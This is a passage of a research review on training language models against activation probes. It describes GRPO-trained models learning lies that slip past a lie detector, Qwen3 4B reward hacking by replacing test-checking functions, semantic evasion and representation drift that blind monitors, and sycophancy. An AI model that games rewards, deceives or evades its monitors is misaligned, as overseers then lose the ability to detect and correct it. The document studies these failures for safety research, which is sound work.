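They chose λ so that λ · S typically varied three quarters as much as R across 32 answers to the same request. OpenChat-3.5, a separate language model, then wrote up to 32 answers, and they kept the one with the highest corrected reward.

The researchers tested for sycophancy using feedback on 300 poems. They measured it as the gap between how often the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like a poem and how often it did when the user claimed to dislike it. Choosing from more answers widened the gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the corrected one.

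This is encouraging, but the experiment optimized only weakly against the probe. Picking the best of 32 answers can only select wording the model already produces fairly often. Training on the corrected reward could turn rare answers that fool the probe into common ones, which this experiment doesn't test.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probe scores as rewards in training. A probe on a frozen small language model estimates the probability that an answer meets each criterion of a grading scheme, and these probabilities determine the reward. Labelling the 500 answers used to fit and select the probe cost about $2.43, which is part of the method's appeal.

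### A lie detector that only labels data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe only to label training data. They imagined a company with cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive labellers, who always catch lies. The probe acts as a lie detector and selects which answers the expensive labellers check.

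The detector is a linear probe on the last token of an answer, at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Cundy and Gleave fitted it on 5% of a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer to the same question. They then assigned these rewards to the rest:

- 2 for a lie that the detector misses
- 1 for a truthful answer
- −1 for a lie that it catches

An answer whose reward is higher than the other's by d is labelled better with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). By this formula, an undetected lie is labelled better than the truth in 73% of cases and a detected lie in 12%, although the paper gives 5% for detected lies.

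They used these labels to train some models with DPO and others with GRPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores come from a reward model trained on the labels. Neither method uses the lie detector itself during training.

Models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of lies, while those trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates.

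The average lie would not have paid at these detection rates. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen at random earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The average reward for a lie exceeds the reward for the truth only when t is below one third. At t = 0.7, it is −0.1. The GRPO models must therefore have found particular kinds of lie that the detector misses, and nearly all their lies did get past the detector used for labelling.

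Exploration probably explains why GRPO found lies that the detector missed and DPO did not. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to the same question, and each receives its own reward. In DPO, it trains on only one fixed pair of answers per question, which gives it little information about why the label favoured a particular lie. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the DPO model mostly learned how often the labels favoured lies. With a detector that caught 82% of lies and missed 18%, the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers.

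A more accurate detector leaves fewer successful lies for the reward model to learn from. A GRPO model trained with a detector that had a 95% detection rate lied in only 8% of the answers Cundy and Gleave examined. But when they improved the reward model by training it on the exact rewards, the final models generally lied more at the same detection rate.

The KL penalty kept the GRPO model close to a mostly honest reference model. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the KL weight was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as the weight rose. At a weight of 0.001, every answer followed the same template. The KL weight made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

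The models evaded the detector only through their wording, since the reported detector scores come from the original model's activations. The evasion was also incomplete. After training with a 57% detector, one model lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms.

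*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) also restricts the detector to labelling, to avoid the evasion seen when the reward includes a probe penalty. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that this restriction is not enough. A model can no longer gain by shifting its activations, but if it explores, it can still learn which lies receive favourable labels. The exact detection rate at which this happens may differ in other settings, because their experiments used one dataset, simulated labellers and a starting model already trained to be honest.

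### Toxicity probes that choose preference pairs

Wehner and Fritz's preference experiment reduced toxicity much more than their supervised penalty. For each of 10,000 prompts, they generated five replies with the original Gemma 3 1B and scored them for toxicity using a probe on that model's activations. They labeled the lowest-scoring reply as preferred and the highest-scoring as rejected, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. In a comparison run, they used a text classifier instead of the probe to select the pairs.

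| Pairs selected by | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used for selection | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three runs reduced toxicity from 23%. Perplexity on toxic comments rose from 39 to between 41 and 42 in each.

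Surprisingly, toxicity was easier to detect after training with probe-selected pairs than with classifier-selected pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has an incentive to keep the features the probes detect, because it has to tell preferred replies from rejected ones by their probe scores. They argue that it has no such incentive with the text classifier.

The training objective doesn't support this explanation as stated. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the DPO loss is

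−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and π₀ is the original model. It contains the probabilities of two texts and no activations or probe scores. The scores come from the original model and are fixed before training starts. Both kinds of run therefore have the same loss, and only the choice of replies differs. A weaker version could still be true. Probe-selected replies differ strongly along w in the original model, and learning to prefer one over the other might strengthen features along that direction.

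The size of the effect is also doubtful. After the model was trained on classifier-selected pairs, the old held-out probes had a higher AUROC than the fresh ones (0.866 against 0.770). If both kinds of probe were tested on comparable replies, a linear direction with an AUROC of 0.866 still existed, and training the fresh probes did not recover it. In that case, the 0.770 partly reflects too little data and understates how much the model still represents.

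Too few toxic replies would explain this. At a toxicity rate of 11%, 500 training replies include only 55 toxic ones. A test set of 100 replies would include 11, giving an AUROC of 0.77 a standard error of about 0.09. The gap between one probe and the classifier could then be due to chance, especially since each condition had only one training run.

Using the same text classifier to select the pairs and to label the replies for the probes may also have made the test harder. Training against the classifier should remove the replies it scores as clearly toxic and leave borderline ones, which would be harder for any probe to rank. Testing all three models on one fixed set of labelled texts would remove this problem. Repeating the experiment with randomly selected pairs would show how much DPO itself changes the probes' accuracy.

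### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train a model to correct its own false claims. Checking the facts in every answer with a large model and web search is too expensive in a long training run, so the Goodfire researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a limited set of claims and corrections. They then fitted probes on Gemma 3 12B to predict Gemini's verdicts.

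One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another flags those that are probably false. In a separate context, the model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Two more probes score the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is the corresponding probe's score multiplied by ratings of how legible and relevant the response is. The reward probes use activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text.

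After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own.
- 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 came from the retractions and corrections themselves.

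Most of the improvement depends on running the probes after training as well. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The 10 points are still a real change in behaviour, though an indirect one, because the reward applied only to retractions and corrections. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

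Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and did the final evaluation, so the same errors could appear in both. The researchers audited the labels by hand to guard against this.

Goodfire tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained Gemma by having them pick the best of 32 responses, using activations from either the original or the trained model. The share of false claims successfully corrected or retracted was essentially the same with both sets of activations. Goodfire's summary of the project, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations.

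That conclusion goes further than the test. Picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal a shift shared by all of them. The reward also did not favor changes in the model's activations, since the probes never read them during training. And reinforcement learning sometimes hardly changes activations. In a preliminary experiment by Tsatsos, public models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to those of their base models, and a probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

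Training can still optimize the text against the probe when the copy is frozen. Fel and colleagues used the same kind of reward to reduce harmfulness, and with prolonged training the answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores.

Detecting such problems requires an evaluation that uses something other than the reward probe. *Drop the Act* (2026) trains models to avoid reasoning that is only for show and also runs its probe on a frozen copy. But it computes its performativity ratio, the share of reasoning that counts as show, from the probe's scores, so a fall in this ratio could mean more genuine reasoning or merely wording that the probe scores lower.

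### Rewards from the model in training

Running a second copy of a model takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer to use activations that the model being trained already computes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on Qwen3 4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Reward hacking means earning the reward through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In their experiment, the model writes code for programming problems and can replace the function that is supposed to check its solution.

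The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model lost 3 points if the probe flagged its answer. The probe was a small non-linear network trained on examples of deception unrelated to coding. Each training step used 256 answers, and the researchers trained for 400 steps with ten random seeds.

The penalty mostly failed. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the final models solved slightly fewer problems honestly than the untrained model.

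To find out why, the researchers ran each answer through both the current and the original model and compared the probe's scores. They define representation drift as

drift = score on the trained model's activations − score on the original model's activations

for the same text. Suppose the original model's activations give a hacked answer a score of 0.60, and the trained model's give 0.36. The drift is −0.24, and the answer slips below this probe's threshold of 0.48 although no word has changed. If the original model's activations already give a score below the threshold, the probe misjudges the text itself, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion.

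Semantic evasion came first in every run with a probe penalty. Drift followed only after hacking had become common, and averaged −0.24 (95% CI −0.37 to −0.12). Testing only at the end of training would not have revealed this order.

The early failure did not require much ingenuity from the model. On hacks by models trained without a penalty, the probe caught 51% and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other answers. If the model solves 35% of problems honestly, the average rewards are:

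- hacking: 3.5 − 0.51 · 3 = 1.97
- trying to solve the problem: 0.5 + 0.35 · 3 − 0.096 · 3 = 1.26

Hacking therefore earned more reward than trying, even before the model had learned anything about the probe. For a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors, the same calculation gives 0.80 for hacking and 1.25 for trying. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit.

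The later drift is harder to explain, since the reward contains no ∇S term. Learning to hack doesn't seem to cause it, because when the researchers excluded flagged answers from the update instead of penalizing them, some models still hacked but their activations did not drift. The drift was also concentrated near the probe's layer. Activations drifted strongly at layer 22, which the penalty used, and somewhat at layer 18. They didn't drift at layer 9, and scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. One possible mechanism is that reinforcing an answer strengthens whatever activations accompanied it. If low-scoring answers share some internal state, the model may gradually carry that state into other answers.

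The KL penalty may have been too weak to prevent this. Its weight was 0.001, compared with Cundy and Gleave's default of 0.1, though differences in rewards and training code make the numbers only roughly comparable.

### Which interventions worked better

A probe fitted on actual hacks from the coding task worked much better than the deception probe. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same researchers, fitted a linear probe on such hacks and penalized the answers it flagged, without using a gradient from the probe. None of the three runs with this penalty ended in hacking, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training. Excluding flagged answers was less reliable, and one of three runs ended in hacking.

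The later paper tested the idea with more seeds and measured drift. Its new probe, fitted on hacks from three earlier training runs, suppressed hacking throughout. There was no drift when the researchers repeated those three runs with the same seeds, but the average drift was −0.32 with seven new seeds, so a run can damage the probe even without hacking.

In one run with the original deception probe, Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold so far that the probe initially flagged about 60% of answers. The model never started hacking, so all these flags were false alarms. Over 400 steps, the flags almost disappeared and drift reached about −0.2. The probe then caught only 48% of hacked answers from other models, down from 89%. A developer could not have detected this drop from the model's own answers.

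Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more often but caused somewhat more drift. They also sometimes led the model to give answers that made no real attempt at the problem. 40% of runs ended this way when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution.

Excluding flagged answers avoids drift but depends on catching nearly everything related to the unwanted behaviour. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in hacking. Exclusion removed successful hacks but kept correct solutions that also replaced the test function, so training also reinforced the replacement.

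On medical questions, the model could gain points by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Using easier questions, lowering the probe's threshold and excluding flagged answers together reduced sycophancy by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by about 1 point. The threshold was so low that the probe flagged 48% of acceptable answers in tests.

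The same approach reduced hacking by only 9 points when the hack was inventing facts in short biographies. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its original data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. A conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%, but the full paper finds no method that eliminates hacking without some loss of performance.

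### How much the gradient contributes

The clearest difference is speed. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a frozen-probe penalty moved harmful activations across the probe's boundary within five steps, or 80 answers. In the low-threshold run on Qwen3 4B, the probe lost about half its ability to catch hacks over 400 steps, or 102,400 answers. These figures can't be compared precisely because the models, probes and learning rates differ. But the gradient formula would suggest a large difference, since a reward pushes activations towards lower scores only indirectly.

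Training through the probe also changes the activations in ways that a reward from a frozen copy may not. Fel and colleagues found that it made activation vectors longer. Some eventually exceeded a cut-off beyond which the training code ignores a token, so the penalty no longer corrected those tokens and a low loss became misleading. With a reward from a frozen copy, vector lengths in Llama stayed within 3% of the original, but Mistral's final layers became harder to monitor.

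This comparison changes both whether a gradient passes through the probe and which model's activations the probe reads, so it can't separate their effects. The Qwen3 experiments suggest that both matter, because activations drifted even without a gradient when the probe read the model being trained. A direct test would train the same model with the same probe in three ways: with a gradient through the probe, with a reward from the model's own activations, and with a reward from a frozen copy's activations. Comparing the resulting models at equal levels of unwanted behaviour would show how much each choice reduces detectability.

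## What a fresh probe's success shows

A high AUROC from a fresh probe means that a linear classifier can separate a particular set of labelled texts by their activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* concludes more broadly that training against probes need not undermine later monitoring. To support that conclusion, the probe must also work on other text and respond to harmfulness or dishonesty itself, not to something correlated with it in the labelled data. The evidence for this is fairly good for harmfulness and much weaker for dishonesty.

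### An earlier dispute over demographic attributes

Fairness researchers ran into the same problem in the 2010s. They wanted text classifiers to ignore an author's race, gender or age, so they trained them against an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict the attribute from the first one's internal vectors. The adversary is much like an updated probe, because it keeps learning as the main classifier trains. Its gradient reaches the main classifier with the sign reversed, which trains the main classifier to make the adversary fail.

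Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removed the attribute. They trained small recurrent networks on tweets to predict either whether a tweet's emoji were positive or whether it mentioned another user. They then trained a new classifier to predict the attribute from the finished network's vectors. This classifier had the same design as the adversary, with one hidden layer. The classes were balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

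| Task and attribute | New classifier's accuracy, no adversary in training | New classifier's accuracy, after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in all four cases. On the emoji task, it scored 49.0% on the same data where the new classifier scored 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets left out of the adversarial training, the new classifier scored 59.7%. The adversary may have done worse because the vectors kept changing while it learned, whereas the new classifier trained on fixed ones. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but no method removed the attributes completely.

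In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, disputed what the new classifiers had detected. They repeated the gender and age experiments on the mentions task, then tested the new classifiers on text from other sources.

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, after adversarial training | Gender, no adversary | Gender, after adversarial training |
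| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets from the same collection | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Most of the accuracy disappeared, so Barrett and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had relied on correlations specific to one sample of tweets. The same happened with networks trained without an adversary, where accuracy on age fell from 68% to about 51%. These networks apparently contained little general information about age or gender in the first place, so the experiment could not show whether adversarial training removes such information.

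The reply doesn't refute all of the original result. It did not test race, which had the highest recovered accuracy, and after adversarial training the age classifier did better on blogs than on tweets. A classifier's failure on hotel reviews also doesn't prove that the reviews' vectors contain nothing about the author, because a classifier fitted on reviews might find the attribute along another direction.

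Elazar and Goldberg's result means that a concept may still be readable when the probe in the loss fails, even if that probe adapts during training. Barrett and colleagues' result means that a fresh probe can succeed on held-out texts because of quirks they share with its training texts. Small quirks are enough to explain an accuracy of 54%. They are less likely to explain the AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 that fresh harmfulness probes reached on texts from their own source. But dataset effects can also be large. Lee and colleagues give the example of a set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a bigger one.

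### Tests on other text

The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers fitted each fresh probe on the usual labelled completions, then measured its AUROC on 100 positive and 100 negative examples from each of three other sources. These sources were the original model's answers to the fine-tuning prompts, the benchmarks that measure behaviour (including MASK for honesty), and datasets not used in training or evaluation. The trained models in this test were those with continued probes.

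| Model and concept | Penalty | Fine-tuning prompts | Behaviour benchmarks | Independent data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | none (original) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | linear probe | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| | non-linear polytope | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed, harmfulness | none (original) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| | linear probe | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
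| | non-linear polytope | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 14B, dishonesty | none (original) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| | linear probe | 0.99 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| | non-linear polytope | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

For harmfulness, the probes transfer to new sources, and they do so about as well after training as before, which answers much of Barrett and colleagues' objection. The largest drop, from 0.97 to 0.91 on Mistral, is more than twice its standard error, but it is one of 18 comparisons, and Mistral shows no such drop on the other two sources.

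Some of these tests may be easy. A probe could separate the independent data by topic, because they contrast questions about national security and public safety with everyday instructions. The behaviour benchmark is more demanding, because its benign half includes safe prompts that sound alarming, and the probes still reach 0.96 or 0.97. The results are also for the best layer on each source, but a developer would have to choose the layer before seeing the test data.

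For dishonesty, the MASK result matters most because the researchers measured the improvement in honesty on MASK. The probe's AUROC on the original model was 0.73. After training it was 0.72 or 0.69, with a standard error of about 0.04, so the penalty did little measurable damage to detection, but detection was already weak. If the scores of honest and dishonest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.73 catches about 7% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch 83%.

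### The word "bomb" in a recipe

The same researchers also looked at how a fresh probe scores individual words. One of their trained Llama models had turned a request about a bomb into a dessert recipe. The probe rated the recipe as benign on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable though the text is harmless.

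The model may still represent the fact that the user asked for something dangerous, because the activation at "bomb" draws on the earlier request through attention. But the probe may have learned only the word, in which case the high score is a false alarm. This is quite likely, since every token of a harmful answer counts as a harmful example when the probe is fitted. Scoring the same recipe after an innocent request for a dessert would help to distinguish the two explanations. If "bomb" still scored high, the word alone would be enough to produce a high score.

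Other harmfulness probes do depend heavily on words and phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on the last token of harmful and benign prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources but missed most prompts in new harmful sets. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, one probe caught 29% of one new set and 42% of another. The researchers then made harmful prompts innocent while keeping their sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these prompts. Rewording the innocent prompts removed most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40–80% of safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

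These figures come from a fixed boundary, so they don't contradict the high AUROCs on new data, but they point to a weakness in testing on fixed texts. The words are the same before and after fine-tuning, and a model has to represent them to predict what comes next. A probe that mainly detects vocabulary will therefore succeed on almost any model that still works. In *False Sense of Security*, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, without using a language model, reached 84–100% accuracy on prompts from the same sources. Running such a classifier on the texts used for the fresh probes would show how much of the probes' AUROC could be due to vocabulary.

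### When two labels coincide

A probe that detects something other than vocabulary may still not detect the concept it is named for. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model plays a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the bit to an ally and give a rival the opposite answer. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be detecting either, and there is no way to tell which from that data.

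On rival trials, the required answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe's AUROCs for the two always add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. On rival trials, a truth probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer and 0.006 for the truth. Taken alone, the 0.006 looks as if the model had hidden the truth. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000, though it also had about twice as many training examples.

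A fresh probe can score perfectly in validation and still fail on the cases a monitor is meant to catch. In an experiment that changed only the prompt, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, and compared a probe refitted on each version's ally trials with one frozen from a reference version. On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's from 0.875 to 1.000. On one version, both probes scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

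The game is simple, and because the prompt states the bit, the probes may only detect a copy of the prompt. The same ambiguity probably also affects the dishonesty probes on Qwen3 14B. The researchers fitted them on texts in which instructions tell the model to deceive, so dishonest answers may largely coincide with prompts that ask for a lie. Jayabahu found that probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even over inserted replies that stated no answer. A probe that detects such instructions would do very well on instructed lies and much worse on MASK, where the pressure to lie takes other forms.

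### Labels for deception

The low score on MASK could also be partly due to unreliable labels. People can judge whether a text is harmful by reading it, but whether a model is deceiving someone depends on what it believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector. A false answer may be a trained reflex, role-play or an honest report of what the prompt has led the model to believe.

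MASK has the second problem. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions in which the agent snaps to attention, then assured the president that all was well. MASK would count this as a lie, but the model may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When Smith and colleagues asked Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, most of the models judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from actual users. The question may have made the models more suspicious, and Qwen3 14B may react differently. Still, if many of the "lies" in MASK are role-play, a good deception probe should not flag them, and an AUROC of 0.73 would understate how well the probe works.

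The perfect scores on independent data, which come from a setting called the convincing game, are also hard to interpret. That setting inspired another experiment, in which Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt had really changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case the answer "I am Qwen" is false but not deceptive.

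Labels from a model's written reasoning avoid some of this, because a stated plan to deceive leaves little doubt. However, they cover only lies that the model mentions in its reasoning, and a probe fitted on them might detect talk about deception and miss lies that go unmentioned. Refitting a probe after fine-tuning adds another difficulty, because a text that was a lie for the original model is a lie for the fine-tuned one only if the model's beliefs have not changed.

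### Readable but unused

Even a probe that detects the right concept may rely on a part of the activation that has no effect on what the model does. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this can happen with probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. Suppose the activations vary with variance σ² along some principal direction, and that their covariance with the target along it is c. A least-squares probe fitted on n examples, with a penalty λ on large weights, gives that direction the weight

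c / (σ² + λ/n)

If one direction has σ² = 0.0001 and c = 0.001, and another has σ² = 4 and c = 1, an unpenalized probe gives the first a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 0.25, although the first barely varies. With λ/n = 1, the weights are 0.001 and 0.2. An unpenalized probe can therefore point mostly along directions that hardly vary, because a small chance correlation there can produce a large weight.

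Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by replacing the part of one person's activation that lies along the probe's direction with the same part from someone born in another decade. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move to the other person's decade. With the unpenalized probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. When they chose λ by how well the intervention worked, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction optimized for the purpose. Yet the unpenalized probe fitted the birth years better, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the penalized probe.

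Held-out data revealed the problem on Llama but not on a small transformer trained on a synthetic task. On the transformer, the unpenalized probe predicted held-out cases about ten times more accurately than the penalized one, even though changing the activations along the unpenalized probe's direction had no effect. The theory covers only regression probes, and nobody has shown that the fresh probes for harmfulness have this fault. However, Jayabahu saw a similar gap with classifiers. A truth probe classified perfectly, but adding its direction to Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

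Whether a probe needs to read a feature that the model uses depends on what the probe is for. A monitor that screens text can work well with a feature the model doesn't use. But later training could remove that feature without hurting the model's performance, and the monitor might then stop working. An unused feature is also poor evidence that a model still recognizes harmful requests and uses that information when it responds.

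### What a convincing recovery test needs

To show that the model still represents a concept and that a monitor can detect it, an experimenter needs new data, control labels, a matched model trained without the penalty, a fixed false-alarm rate and a causal intervention.

New data should differ from the probe's training texts in topic and style, and the benign examples should sound as alarming as the harmful ones. For deception, the data should also distinguish lying from being told to lie. Some of the text should come from the trained model.

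Control labels show how well a probe can do without the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and subtracted a probe's accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control mostly rewards memorizing words. Shuffling the labels of individual texts doesn't help with a fresh probe either, because its score on held-out texts should be close to 0.5 whatever it detects. A more useful control keeps the labels' link to the suspected shortcut and breaks only their link to the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that might only detect a token's position, by shuffling labels among examples at the same position. For harmfulness, one could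 shuffle labels among answers to the same prompt. A probe that only detects the topic would do as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones.

The matched model needs the same new tests, or nobody can tell whether a poor result like the one on MASK comes from the penalty. Training both models for longer would make the test stronger, because *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning as suppressing behaviour quickly while representations drift slowly.

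A fixed false-alarm rate matters because small changes in AUROC can hide larger changes in detection. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a fall in AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85 reduces the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 25% to 19%. The fresh-probe tests used far too few benign texts to measure this, since 1% of 250 texts is two or three. Shire and Kim also count how many of 250 safe but alarming-sounding prompts a probe flags at its fixed threshold, which would show whether it reacts to words like "bomb".

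The causal intervention has to remove the concept completely. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted single probe directions from small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. A refitted probe was as accurate as before, so the deletion couldn't show whether the model needed the information. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their task accuracy, but less than 3% when Jiang deleted random subspaces of the same size. In the pretrained models, deletion did the most damage several layers before the layer where probes were most accurate, so a model may not use the concept where a fresh probe reads it best. The same test on a model trained against harmfulness probes would show whether the model needs the readable concept to answer a request for a bomb recipe.

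## Whether developers should train against probes

The debate over probe penalties is mainly about auditing. A model might pass every behavioural test while deceiving its developer, and a probe on its activations is one of the few tools that could reveal this. Critics think training against the probe would ruin it for this purpose. Others doubt the damage is inevitable and want more research before anyone rules out probe penalties.

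### The case for holding probes back

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gave the objection its best-known name in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). He argues that developers should train only on what a model outputs, never on how it arrives there or on the techniques researchers use to find out, because people use those techniques to notice misbehaviour and training on them teaches the model to hide its thinking. Byrnes quotes the core of this argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026).

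Byrnes also quotes an earlier version from 2022, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. This version leaves open which effect is larger, and the experiments have produced both effects.

MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (March 2025), uses an example to show the value of a held-out test. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 100 models and tests them only at the end, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

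If the developer instead puts the test into the loss, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change in its weights to pass, every model will pass, so the probability of alignment will stay at about 10%.

Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so a developer who holds the test back has to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes. The example also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. A commenter on the post thinks it more likely that either most of them work or almost none do, in which case testing at the end helps less. The test could also be much weaker. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability of alignment to just 2%. But in the main example, passing a second, independent test that is just as good as the first would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

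*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects to the sharp division between training and testing. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, and that it may be better to train on some and reserve others for testing.

MacDermott's assumption that a model can easily learn to pass the test fits the results for frozen probes. In the harmfulness experiments, activations crossed the frozen probe's boundary within five steps while the model kept complying with harmful requests. With updated probes, harmful compliance fell substantially, which does not fit the assumption. But a developer can check a model's text for harmfulness without a probe. The held-out test matters most for a model that conceals its aims, and the penalty experiments did not use such a model.

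### Whether internals are a special case

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Nanda, who has worked on such methods as a co-author of the reward-hacking experiments on Qwen3 4B, argues against treating the whole area as forbidden. Nanda's argument is that all training chooses a proxy for good behaviour and optimizes it. Developers already do this with a model's text, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why internals should be off limits. Some goals may be easier to specify through internals, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew it was being watched.

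Bronson Schoen disagrees in a comment quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026). A developer who trains on a model's answers can still check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and the activations behind both. After training on activations, the developer has no earlier stage left to check. If the signs of bad behaviour disappear, the activations may simply have become misleading.

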